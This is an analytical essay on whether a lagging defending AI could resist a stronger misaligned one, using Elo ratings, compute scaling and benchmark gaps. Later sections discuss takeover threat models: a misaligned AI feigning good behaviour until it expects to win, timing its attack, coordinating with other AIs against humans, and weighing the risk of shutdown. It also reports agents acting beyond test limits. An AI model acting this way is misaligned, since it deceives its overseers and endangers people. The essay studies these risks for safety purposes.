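The next table shows how well a player who knows only some of the winning totals does against a perfect opponent when they take turns going first. The weaker player picks at random when it doesn't know the right total, and the perfect player adds 1 whenever it is losing.

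| Winning totals the weaker player knows | Its expected score | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05% | 1,320 |
| 21 | 0.2% | 1,080 |
| 16 and 21 | 0.8% | 840 |
| 11, 16 and 21 | 3.1% | 600 |
| 6, 11, 16 and 21 | 12.5% | 340 |
| All five | 50% | 0 |

For example, a player that knows only 16 and 21 has to hit 1, 6 and 11 by luck, with a one in four chance each time. It wins one in 64 of the games it starts and none of the games its opponent starts. Each total it learns adds between 240 and 340 Elo points to its rating, but a player that knows all five can't improve any further.

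Engels and colleagues described the rules to a range of language models, asked each to write a program that plays the game, and had the programs play each other. They measured each model's general ability by its Chatbot Arena rating, which comes from people's votes. Ratings in the counting game were flat among the weakest models, then rose with general ability, and went flat again once the models had found the winning strategy. Some models, mostly weak ones, didn't fit this pattern well. Engels and colleagues think Arena ratings may partly reflect what people like in an answer rather than how intelligent the model is.

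### The curve from general ability to one task

Engels and colleagues describe the pattern with a curve made of three straight pieces. Write g for a model's general rating and E(g) for its rating in one task:

- E(g) = E₁ if g is at most g₁
- E(g) = E₁ + α × (g − g₁) if g is between g₁ and g₂
- E(g) = E₂ if g is at least g₂

A model with a general rating below g₁ isn't capable enough to play the game properly, and above g₂ extra ability no longer helps. Between g₁ and g₂, each point of general rating adds α points in the task, so α equals (E₂ − E₁) / (g₂ − g₁).

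In an invented task, g₁ is 1,100, g₂ is 1,300 and α is 2. The defender's general rating is always 100 points below the attacker's.

| Attacker's general rating | Defender's general rating | Rating gap in the task | Defender's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 1,000 | 0 | 50% |
| 1,150 | 1,050 | 100 | 36% |
| 1,250 | 1,150 | 200 | 24% |
| 1,350 | 1,250 | 100 | 36% |
| 1,450 | 1,350 | 0 | 50% |

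The same general lag doesn't lower the defender's expected score at either end, but cuts it by more than half in the middle. A task with a steeper or flatter slope would give different results. Engels and colleagues also studied four other games in which a weaker side had to supervise or resist a stronger one. They estimated that at a 400-point general gap, the weaker side would succeed in about 9% to 52% of cases, depending on the game, if it could use models of intermediate strength as stepping stones.

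The straight middle section is a simplification, as the paper acknowledges. The reason a curve goes flat at the top also matters. In the counting game, the curve goes flat because the models play perfectly, so a more capable model has no advantage there. But on a test with a maximum score, two systems can both score near the maximum and still differ a lot on anything harder.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-3

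Two tests run by the ARC Prize foundation show how much the choice of test matters. In ARC-AGI-1, a model sees a few examples of a visual pattern and has to apply it to a new case. ARC-AGI-3 puts the model in small interactive games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal.

| Test | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 97.5% | 98.5% | 1 percentage point |
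| ARC-AGI-3 | 30.16% | 62.7% | 32.5 percentage points |

ARC Prize published both scores for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the ARC-AGI-1 score comes from OpenAI's own table of September 2026, and the ARC-AGI-3 score comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published the same month.

The two models look about equal on ARC-AGI-1. Their scores differ by one point, and even that difference might not be real, because different organisations reported the two scores. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored more than twice as high as the other model.

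A few months earlier, ARC-AGI-3 couldn't separate the leading models either, because it was too hard for all of them. When the test launched in March 2026, The Decoder reported that people given no instructions had solved all 135 environments, while every frontier model scored below 1%. Scores then moved from the bottom of the curve to the steep part within about six months.

By one measure it has already reached the top. ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses, which are the software that presents a test's tasks to the model and carries out its moves. The Standard harness lets a model choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

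| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model and the puzzles were the same with both harnesses. Each increase in reasoning effort raised the score with the Standard harness, but with the other harness all four scores were within 1.5 points of each other and did not rise steadily with effort.

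OpenAI had found something similar with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one setting that retains the model's reasoning and another that condenses its conversations. A gap between two systems on this test can therefore come partly from the software around them. A defender could probably fix that kind of lag much faster than it could train a better model.

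A saturated test can sometimes still separate systems if it measures something else. For example, two systems that both solve every level in ARC-AGI-3 could be compared by how many actions they need. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

### Why scores with a ceiling converge

A percentage score is a bounded measure, because it can't go above 100%. Fogelson and colleagues prove that on any bounded measure, the gap between a fast-growing and a slow-growing system eventually closes.

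In their model, two systems start with the same effective training compute, C. (Effective compute counts better algorithms and data as if they were extra computing power.) Each year the faster system's compute grows by a factor of b and the slower one's by a factor of a, where b is larger than a and both are larger than 1. After t years, the systems have compute of C × bᵗ and C × aᵗ. Let P be a measure of performance that changes smoothly with compute and never falls as compute rises. If P has an upper limit, then

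P(C × bᵗ) − P(C × aᵗ) → 0 as t grows

The proof is that a quantity that never falls and can't exceed some limit has to approach a single value. Both systems' compute grows without end, so both approach that value, though the slower system takes longer. The slower system's compute does have to keep growing, because if it stayed fixed, the system might never get near that value.

The theorem applies to a chess program's win rate against humans, but not necessarily to its Bradley–Terry strength, which may have no ceiling. Suppose two programs start out as strong as the human champion in a game without draws, and each program's strength is proportional to its compute, as in the two-thirds rule for Hex. One program's compute grows fivefold each year, and the other's doubles.

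| Years | Fast program beats the human | Slow program beats the human | Slow program beats the fast one | Rating gap | Slow program's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 67% | 29% | 159 | 0.6 years |
| 2 | 96% | 80% | 14% | 318 | 1.1 years |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89% | 6% | 478 | 1.7 years |
| 5 | 99.97% | 97% | 1% | 796 | 2.8 years |
| 10 | 99.99999% | 99.9% | 0.01% | 1,592 | 5.7 years |

After ten years, the two programs' win rates against the human differ by only a tenth of a percentage point, but the slow program wins only about one in 9,500 games against the fast one. The slow program's progress would help a defender that has to stop human criminals, but it would be of almost no use against the fast program.

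In this example, the slow program's lag in years keeps growing. A defender that always stayed one year behind would keep the 280-point gap calculated earlier from the two-thirds rule. A growing lag and a constant lag are therefore very different problems, even though both can look like convergence on a bounded test.

### When a gap lasts

The gap can close even on a measure with no ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues show that this happens if performance grows reasonably regularly and more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Squaring the compute from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ units raises this double logarithm, in base 10, only from 1.30 to 1.60.

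If performance grows exactly in proportion to the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, the gap between the two systems approaches a constant. After many years, the logarithm of each system's compute is roughly proportional to the number of years, so the ratio of the two logarithms approaches a constant. Taking another logarithm turns that constant ratio into a constant difference. Elo ratings that rise with the logarithm of compute grow far faster, which is why the gap in the table widens by 159 points every year.

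However, ratings in Hex and the counting game stop rising at perfect play, and in chess, draws can limit ratings well before that point. Fogelson and colleagues say chess engines might be able to improve indefinitely, "or at least for many, many orders of magnitude" of compute. If a ceiling is that far away, it may not matter in practice.

The theorem about bounded measures has the same timing problem, because it doesn't predict when the gap will close. The gap usually widens first, as in the first year of the table. It may take decades to close, and a defender could lose long before then.

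The theorem is also easy to overinterpret, because any two systems that keep improving will eventually get nearly every question right on a test with fixed questions. When two models' scores converge near 100%, the convergence reflects the test at least as much as the models.

The theorem does not cover contests in which only the better performer gets anything. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract that goes to whichever model scores highest. Even if two models' scores become almost identical, the slightly better one could win the contract every time. If luck also affects the outcome, a win rate or a rating describes the contest better. A conflict between an attacker and a defender could resemble either case.

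### Counting errors instead of correct answers

The same results that give a bounded score can often give an unbounded one too. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so it got 2.5% wrong, and GPT-6 Astra scored 98.5%, so it got 1.5% wrong. Suppose each system has to complete a series of similar tasks without an error, and its errors are independent.

| | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
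| Score on one task | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| Chance of 50 correct in a row | 28% | 47% |
| Longest run with an even chance of no errors | 27 tasks | 46 tasks |

A one-point difference in score corresponds to a difference of about 70% in how long a run each system can manage. Run length has no ceiling, because it roughly doubles each time the error rate halves.

Fogelson and colleagues apply the same reasoning to time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a person. In their illustration, the fast and slow systems' success rates converge on tasks of a fixed length, such as one hour, but the gap between their time horizons keeps growing.

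Using a well-known estimate of how language models improve with scale, Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times the training compute. Ten times the compute would cut errors by about 30%. So if an attacker erred in 1% of its steps, a defender with a tenth of the compute would err in about 1.4%. They would score almost the same on a test of single steps. Over 100 steps, the attacker would have a 37% chance of making no errors and the defender a 24% chance.

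That is a smaller disadvantage than in Hex, where a player with a tenfold shortage wins 5% to 9% of games. But the calculation assumes that each side works on its own task, while in Hex each player also tries to make the other fail. It also assumes that errors in different parts of a task are independent, which they often aren't.

Bounded measures can also be falsely reassuring about misalignment. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a test may record how often a model misbehaves but not how much harm it does each time. If the rate of misbehaviour halved every year while the harm per incident tripled because models were more capable, expected harm would rise by 50% a year even as test scores improved.

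### The gap between open and closed models

Open-weight models, whose trained networks anyone can download, are a current example of AI systems that lag behind others. Most of the best models are closed, meaning that people can use them only through a website or programming interface.

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, rates both kinds of model. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the rankings by the Chinese news site IT之家, gives ratings for 23 to 29 November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the general ranking at 1527 (margin of error 10 points), and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was at 1488 (margin of error 4 points). Arena's own table from earlier that month lists licences, and Kimi K3 was the highest-rated model in it that wasn't proprietary.

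The gap is 39 points, so the Elo formula gives Kimi K3 an expected score of 44% against Gemini. If the two margins of error are independent, the gap is probably between 28 and 50 points, which would put Kimi K3's expected score between 43% and 46%.

The gap is much wider on Arena's separate ranking for web development, where people compare websites and apps that the models have built.

| Ranking | Closed model | Its rating | Kimi K3's rating | Gap | Kimi K3's expected score |
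|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 | 1488 | 39 | 44% |
| Web development | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1769 | 1658 | 111 | 35% |
| Web development | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1822 | 1658 | 164 | 28% |

(Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Arena doesn't list as proprietary either, was at 1683 in web development. That would reduce the gap to the leader to 139 points.)

The general ranking seems fairly insensitive to capability at the top. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, scored 1503 in November, only 24 points behind the leader. Its much newer successor, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 1507. Arena's table also has an entry at 1288 whose price and position match the original GPT-4 from March 2023. By the Elo formula, that model would still win about one vote in five against the leader, more than three and a half years after its release.

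### How the lag looks in months

Epoch AI compares models with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number. It estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, with a gap of 8 index points. Its previous estimate was three months and 7 points.

An index like this can avoid saturation by combining easy and hard tests. Fogelson and colleagues describe one method, in which each test score follows an S-shaped curve as a system's underlying capability increases, and a statistical model estimates the capability that best explains all of the system's scores. A test that every system passes adds little information about the best ones, but harder tests can still separate them.

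Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6 on the index. Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 153.5 when it came out five months earlier, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. It was also about 6 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, then the best closed model in Epoch's table. These figures are uncertain because Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159.

Arena points don't convert into months at a stable rate. The two estimates, a lag of four months and a gap of 39 Arena points, together imply about 10 points a month. But Claude Opus 4.6 was nine months older than Gemini 4 Carbon and only 24 points behind it, which is less than 3 points a month. The two estimates also cover different periods, because Epoch published its estimate of the lag in May and the Arena ratings are from November.

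If compute grows fivefold a year, a four-month lag means the leader has 1.7 times as much compute as the follower. In board games, that would give the leader an advantage of 93 Elo points under the two-thirds rule for Hex, and 51 points in Connect Four and Pentago. The Arena gap is smaller than both, though there is no particular reason to expect ratings based on chatbot votes to rise with compute at the same rate as board game ratings.

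The same lag can also look very different when measured in compute rather than time. In Epoch's table, Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2 on the index and GPT-5 scores 150.0, and Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months later. But Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 used only about one-eleventh as much training compute, though it labels its estimate for GPT-5 speculative. Moonshot presumably made up most of the difference with better methods, which a calculation based on compute alone would leave out.

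The lag is longer on some tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities in October 2026. On a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, open-weight models were about seven months behind. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, so the estimate from private tests may be more accurate. For a defender of computer networks, the cyber figure is more relevant than the four-month average.

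### Why a vote is not a contest

On Arena, a person writes a request, two models answer it separately, and the person votes for the answer they prefer. Neither model can block the other, deceive it or look for its weaknesses, so the weaker model's expected score of 44% may not show how well it would defend against the stronger one.

The requests may also be too easy to show the difference. Arena (2026) presents its general ranking as showing which model is best at everyday chat. When both models answer a simple question correctly, the vote depends on things like tone, length and layout. IT之家 cautions that the ratings reflect people's preferences and are not an absolute test of ability.

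Here are two situations that would both give Gemini its 56% expected score against Kimi K3:

1. On every kind of request, people prefer Gemini's answer 56% of the time.
2. On 89% of requests the models are equally good and the votes split evenly. On the other 11%, Gemini's answer is always better.

The rating gap is 39 points in both situations, so the weaker model would do equally well in either if the two competed on a random sample of these requests. But an attacker wouldn't pick its targets at random. In the second situation, it could choose only the 11% of requests where it always does better, and the defender's expected score would fall from 44% to zero.

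## Whether a conflict between AI systems would resemble these games

Win rates in board games help predict the outcome of a conflict between AI systems only if the conflict resembles a board game in relevant ways. People disagree most about headroom, the distance between current performance and the best possible performance. Top chess programs already defend so well from a level start that they mostly draw. If a real conflict has much more headroom than chess, a lagging defender can't count on a draw.

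### The case for enormous headroom

Anyone can learn to draw at tic-tac-toe against any opponent, because the game has so few positions that extra intelligence soon stops helping. Several readers made this point in reply to titotal, the amateur who beat Stockfish nine times in ten with an extra queen. Chess has more positions, so skill keeps helping for longer, and the physical world has far more possibilities than chess. One reader compared humans in the real world to a four-year-old who is playing a third game of chess and keeps forgetting half the rules. Another concluded that even a small advantage in intelligence is probably decisive in the real world.

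Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to defeat humanity as easily as chess programs beat the best players. They don't claim to know how. On the book's website, *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* argues that this doesn't matter, because an ordinary player who can't predict Stockfish's moves can still easily predict that it will win.

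The history of computer chess supports part of this case, since it shows that the best humans played well below the highest possible level. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman level, which they reached in 2006. The top rating on the list it used then rose from 2902 to 3558 by 2020. With that gap, the top program of 2006 would have an expected score of about 2% against that of 2020.

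In Yudkowsky's satirical short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a small-town chess player named Mr. Humman believes he has reached a "top tier" in which nobody is really better than anybody else, and gives himself a 40% chance against an International Master. After losing, he suggests they play as a team to cover each other's weaknesses. The master answers that Humman surely knows many things the master doesn't, but that chess is small enough for one player simply to be better. That answer leaves some hope for a weaker defending AI, since the world is larger than chess and the defender might be better at some part of it.

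Having a lot of room to improve doesn't by itself make a small advantage decisive, though. Two four-year-olds in their third game are about as far from perfect play as players can be, but the slightly better one wins only slightly more often because both blunder constantly. In European Go ratings, a 100-point advantage likewise raises the stronger player's chance of winning much more among professionals than among beginners.

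In Hex, a defender with a tenth of its opponent's compute was at no disadvantage on a board where both sides played perfectly, but lost nearly every game on a larger one. On a still larger board, the same shortage should lower the defender's rating by about the same number of points, because ratings rose with compute at roughly the same rate on every board. Headroom allows a difference in ability to have its full effect, but the size of that effect depends on how steeply results respond to ability.

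Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind a gap like the one between an adult and a four-year-old, where the adult wins every time. An aligned AI a few months behind a misaligned one could be a much closer match. MIRI, the research institute where both work, reports that its research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments act soon. A review of their book in Lawfare treats it as an open question whether a misaligned AI would succeed.

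### The case for low ceilings

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, think chess is unusual in how far it lets AI surpass people. In many other tasks, they think, chance limits how well anyone can do, and trained people are already near that limit. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

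Kapoor came to this view partly through his doctoral research. In a podcast for the Carnegie Endowment, he describes how he and Narayanan found major flaws in the methods behind models that predict civil wars. If forecasting accuracy can only get so high, the theorem about bounded measures applies, and a lagging defender should eventually forecast about as well as its attacker.

Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, explain why better information processing may bring diminishing returns over long periods. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow until the forecast is no better than a rule of thumb. As an illustration, suppose errors double every three days. If a forecaster starts with an error of ε and the forecast becomes useless at an error of L, it stays useful for

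3 × log₂(L/ε) days

Measurements a thousand times more precise therefore extend the forecast by about 30 days, and measurements a million times more precise extend it by about 60. An attacker with an enormous advantage in data and computing power would still forecast only a month or two further ahead.

Barak and Edelman also compare the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests, grouped by later occupation. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, doctors 1.2 and mayors 0.6. If quick reasoning were the key to leading large organisations, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%. But these figures cover a narrow human range. Employers also choose leaders for experience, contacts and temperament, so the scores are weak evidence about an AI far outside that range.

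Their best argument for a defender is that humans would have AI tools too. They distinguish short-term work, such as writing a program or designing a bridge, from long-term strategy, which nobody can judge until years later, and they expect AI to help most with short-term work. An AI with its own long-term plans would therefore face humans who have AI engineers and advisers, and its advantage would shrink to whatever its strategic planning added. Correspondence chess is a little like this, since both players use engines.

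Physical limits may narrow the attacker's options too. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that humans understand the physics of energy so well that they have probably at least considered any technology a superintelligence would build to produce power.

One good reply to the argument from chaos is that a planner can correct its course along the way, so it doesn't need an accurate forecast of the distant future. Stockfish can't predict on move 10 what the board will look like on move 60, but it chooses each move from the current position. Even one of titotal's readers who was defending the argument from chaos suggested that controlling the world's weather might take fewer resources than predicting it a year ahead.

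A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay replied that an AI needs only one long-term strategy that works, so the essay would have to show that every such strategy fails. The essay's example of people helped by AI also looks weaker in chess. Teams of humans and engines used to beat engines alone, but Barak and Edelman note that there seems to have been no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the human would add nothing.

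Recent evidence on persuasion also counts against the low-ceiling view. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, treats their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or likely to become so. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, report that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Giving to charity isn't quite the same as acting against one's own interests, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion could still hold in its strict form, but human experts were clearly further from the ceiling than it suggested.

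Some parts of a conflict probably leave more room for improvement than others. Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass current human performance at hacking, which is mostly short-term work by their definition. If an attacker could win by breaking into computers, its lead in hacking would matter even if nobody could plan ten years ahead.

### A position that Stockfish misjudges

A program can dominate a game and still misjudge positions that beginners understand. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* demonstrates this with a fortress, a position in which the side with fewer pieces sits behind a barrier that the other side can't break. Black, who has fewer pieces, can just move the king back and forth, but Stockfish evaluates the position as winning for White. Its evaluation changes to a draw only when its search gets close to the fifty-move rule, which lets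 a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

According to the post, Leela does no better in these positions. The post also describes, from memory, a similar fortress ten moves into a puzzle that the engine had misjudged. A commenter explains that Stockfish's developers test every change by having the engine play itself. Fortresses are rare, and detecting them hasn't added enough strength to justify the extra complexity.

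The author concludes from this that an AI could take over the world without being better than people at everything. An AI that dominated humans at every task except the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual reasoning, would still be very dangerous. That seems right when situations that expose the weakness are rare and the opponent can't create them.

But the weakness in the chess example is harmless, since Stockfish may overestimate its chances against a fortress but still gets a draw. KataGo's misjudgement of rings cost it whole games, and its opponents could set up the rings on purpose. A defender should therefore care whether it can steer the conflict towards an attacker's weakness and whether the resulting mistake would do lasting damage.

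### Hidden information and chance

In chess and Go, both players see the whole board, while an AI could prepare an attack in secret. As titotal noted, this should favour the smarter side. A defender may learn little even by watching the attacker. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, an essay built around the video game Dota 2, observes that expert play may not look very different from average play.

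Secrecy can also protect a weaker defender. Suppose an attacker can strike one of ten equally valuable targets, and the defender can fully protect seven. If the defender picks the seven at random and keeps its choice secret, the attack fails 70% of the time, however intelligent the attacker is. If the attacker learns which seven are protected, it always succeeds. A failed attack that leaves both sides where they started resembles a draw, though the attacker may be able to try again.

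Chance favours whichever side is weaker. Suppose luck alone settles 20% of conflicts, with equal odds for each side, and skill settles the rest. A defender that would win 1% of contests of pure skill then wins

0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 1% = 10.8%

If the aligned side were stronger, the same luck would raise its chance of losing from 1% to 10.8%. This is one reason a large lead doesn't make a defender completely safe.

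Uncertainty might deter an attacker, even though luck doesn't produce draws by itself. Barak and Edelman list deterrence alongside prevention and alignment as a way to stop bad behaviour. An AI that expected its developers to shut it down after a failed attack might decide that a one-in-ten chance of failure was too high. If it expected them to replace it soon anyway, it would have less to lose by attacking.

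### Actions outside the rules

Stockfish can't edit the board, threaten its opponent or refuse to stop when it loses. AI agents have more options, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents under test had acted on systems beyond the test's limits. The absence of rules should generally help the more capable side, since it is likely to notice more of the available options.

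Physical resources also help the side that has them. titotal observed that it's hard to outthink a missile heading for your servers. Governments can also change the rules of an economy. Two of titotal's readers discussed this using Operation Bernhard, Germany's scheme to forge British banknotes in the Second World War. One saw it as evidence that institutions are easy to bring down. The other replied that Britain could have issued more secure notes and used tax and bank records to restore people's wealth. Such options help the defender only while its side still controls the institutions and can react in time.

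A real conflict also has no turns. Another reader pointed out that a fast AI could make a thousand moves for each move by a human. A defending AI could remove most of that disadvantage by running at a similar speed, unless a human had to approve each response.

Many chess games are drawn only because the rules require it. Without the fifty-move rule, a side with extra rooks could keep trying to break a fortress indefinitely and wait for the defender to tire. A real conflict has no such rule, so a stand-off lasts only until one side is able and willing to break it.

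### More than two sides

Several defenders may stop an attack that one alone would not. Under the two-thirds rule for Hex, an AI a year behind its attacker wins one contest in six. If five such defenders each have an independent one-in-six chance of stopping an attack, and a single success is enough, at least one succeeds 60% of the time. If all five have the same weakness, the chance could stay at one in six.

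There can also be many attackers. Some people argue that competition between many AI systems will keep humans safe. According to *Michael Thiessen's Shortform*, Yudkowsky often replies that the systems will coordinate with each other and not with us, and Thiessen thinks this is probably true. An aligned AI is meant to stay on the human side, so the reply applies to defenders only if their alignment fails.

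In the discussion below *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a critique of a well-known scenario about superintelligence, a commenter argues that it may be fine for weaker systems to be misaligned as long as the most powerful ones aren't. The commenter compares this to murder, which societies deal with by hunting down murderers rather than giving everyone body armour. Police can do this because they are usually much stronger than the murderer, so a defending AI that lags behind its attacker can't rely on the same method.

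In a conflict with three or more sides, a weak AI can survive without winning anything. A stronger AI might leave it alone because attacking it would expose the attacker to a third party. This is closer to a balance of power than to a draw in chess, and the protection ends if the stronger sides make a deal.

### Choosing when to start

The organisers of a chess match decide when it begins, but a misaligned AI could choose when to start a conflict by behaving well until it expected to win. One of titotal's readers thought any capable AI would do this. Another argued that a smarter side with few resources would be unlikely to start an open war from a bad position, because it would first make alliances, hide and gather resources. titotal's hopeful scenario depends on people discovering the AI before it has finished preparing.

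An average lag is misleading because the attacker chooses when to attack. Suppose a defender's lag varies between one and eight months and averages four. Under the two-thirds rule, with compute growing fivefold a year, the defender's expected score is 37% at the average lag. If the attacker waits until the lag is eight months, that score falls to 25%.

Waiting has risks for the attacker too. Its developers may discover its aims, release a stronger aligned system or improve their monitoring. An AI that expected its chances to get worse might attack early, when the defender had a better chance of holding out. A defender that identified the threat first could also choose when to act, perhaps shutting the other system down before a fight began.

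Between AI systems, the closest equivalent of a draw is a conflict that never starts. The defender survives, but it can't tell from the absence of an attack whether the attacker has given up or is still preparing.

### One weak point or a chain of steps

Unlike two chess players, an attacker and a defender usually have different aims. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* describes a "many-to-one" problem, in which the defence must secure many vulnerabilities and the offence needs only one success. Defences also have to be installed everywhere they are needed. Narayanan, in slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, points to a big gap between AI models and products. Even an excellent defensive model doesn't protect a power station until somebody installs it there, and that delay adds to any lag the model already has.

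However, an attacker who breaks into a computer may still have to complete several more steps to take over a country, and those steps give the defender more chances to notice. The table assumes that each entry point has a 1% chance of being vulnerable and that the attacker has an 80% chance of completing each later step unnoticed. It also assumes that all these chances are independent and that a single discovery stops the attack.

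| Entry points | Later steps | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 0 | 63% |
| 100 | 5 | 21% |
| 100 | 10 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 11% |

Going from one entry point to 100 is disastrous for the defender if the attack needs no further steps once the attacker gets in. If it needs ten more, it usually fails, even though the attacker almost always gets in through one of 1,000 entry points. An attack that does all its damage at once, such as the release of a pathogen, would have few later steps for the defender to interrupt.

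Some defences might reach the equivalent of perfect play. Barak and Edelman suggest that people with AI tools could greatly expand the use of formally verified software, which comes with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. If the proof covered every way into the software, greater intelligence would not help an attacker break in, just as no opponent can beat a perfect checkers player. But a proof covers only what its specification describes, so an attacker could still deceive an employee or tamper with the hardware.

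### When a stalemate counts as survival

Even a defender that only has to avoid defeat may need more than passive defence. Thiessen gives the example of an AI that guards a home. Another AI could cut off the guard's power or destroy its processor with a laser, so the guard would have to monitor and control a much larger part of the world than the home. A defender that needs that much control has to win many other contests to get a draw.

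Small risks also add up over time, as they did over a series of correspondence games. Suppose a defender in a stand-off has a 1% risk of defeat each month. If that risk stays constant, the defender has a 30% chance of surviving ten years and a 0.2% chance of surviving fifty. If the monthly risk halves every year, the defender has a 79% chance of surviving indefinitely, because the later risks become too small to add much.

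A stalemate can therefore lead to lasting survival if the defender's monthly risk of defeat keeps falling quickly enough. The defender might reduce that risk by catching up, fixing vulnerabilities or finding and disabling the attacker. A commenter on *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* thinks defences of the kind the post discusses would work against AI of roughly human ability but not against one that could strategise at a truly superhuman level. The commenter expects them to provide months to years of extra safety, which might still be crucial for bridging the gap. If the attacker improved faster than the defender during that time, the monthly risk would rise and the stalemate would only delay defeat.
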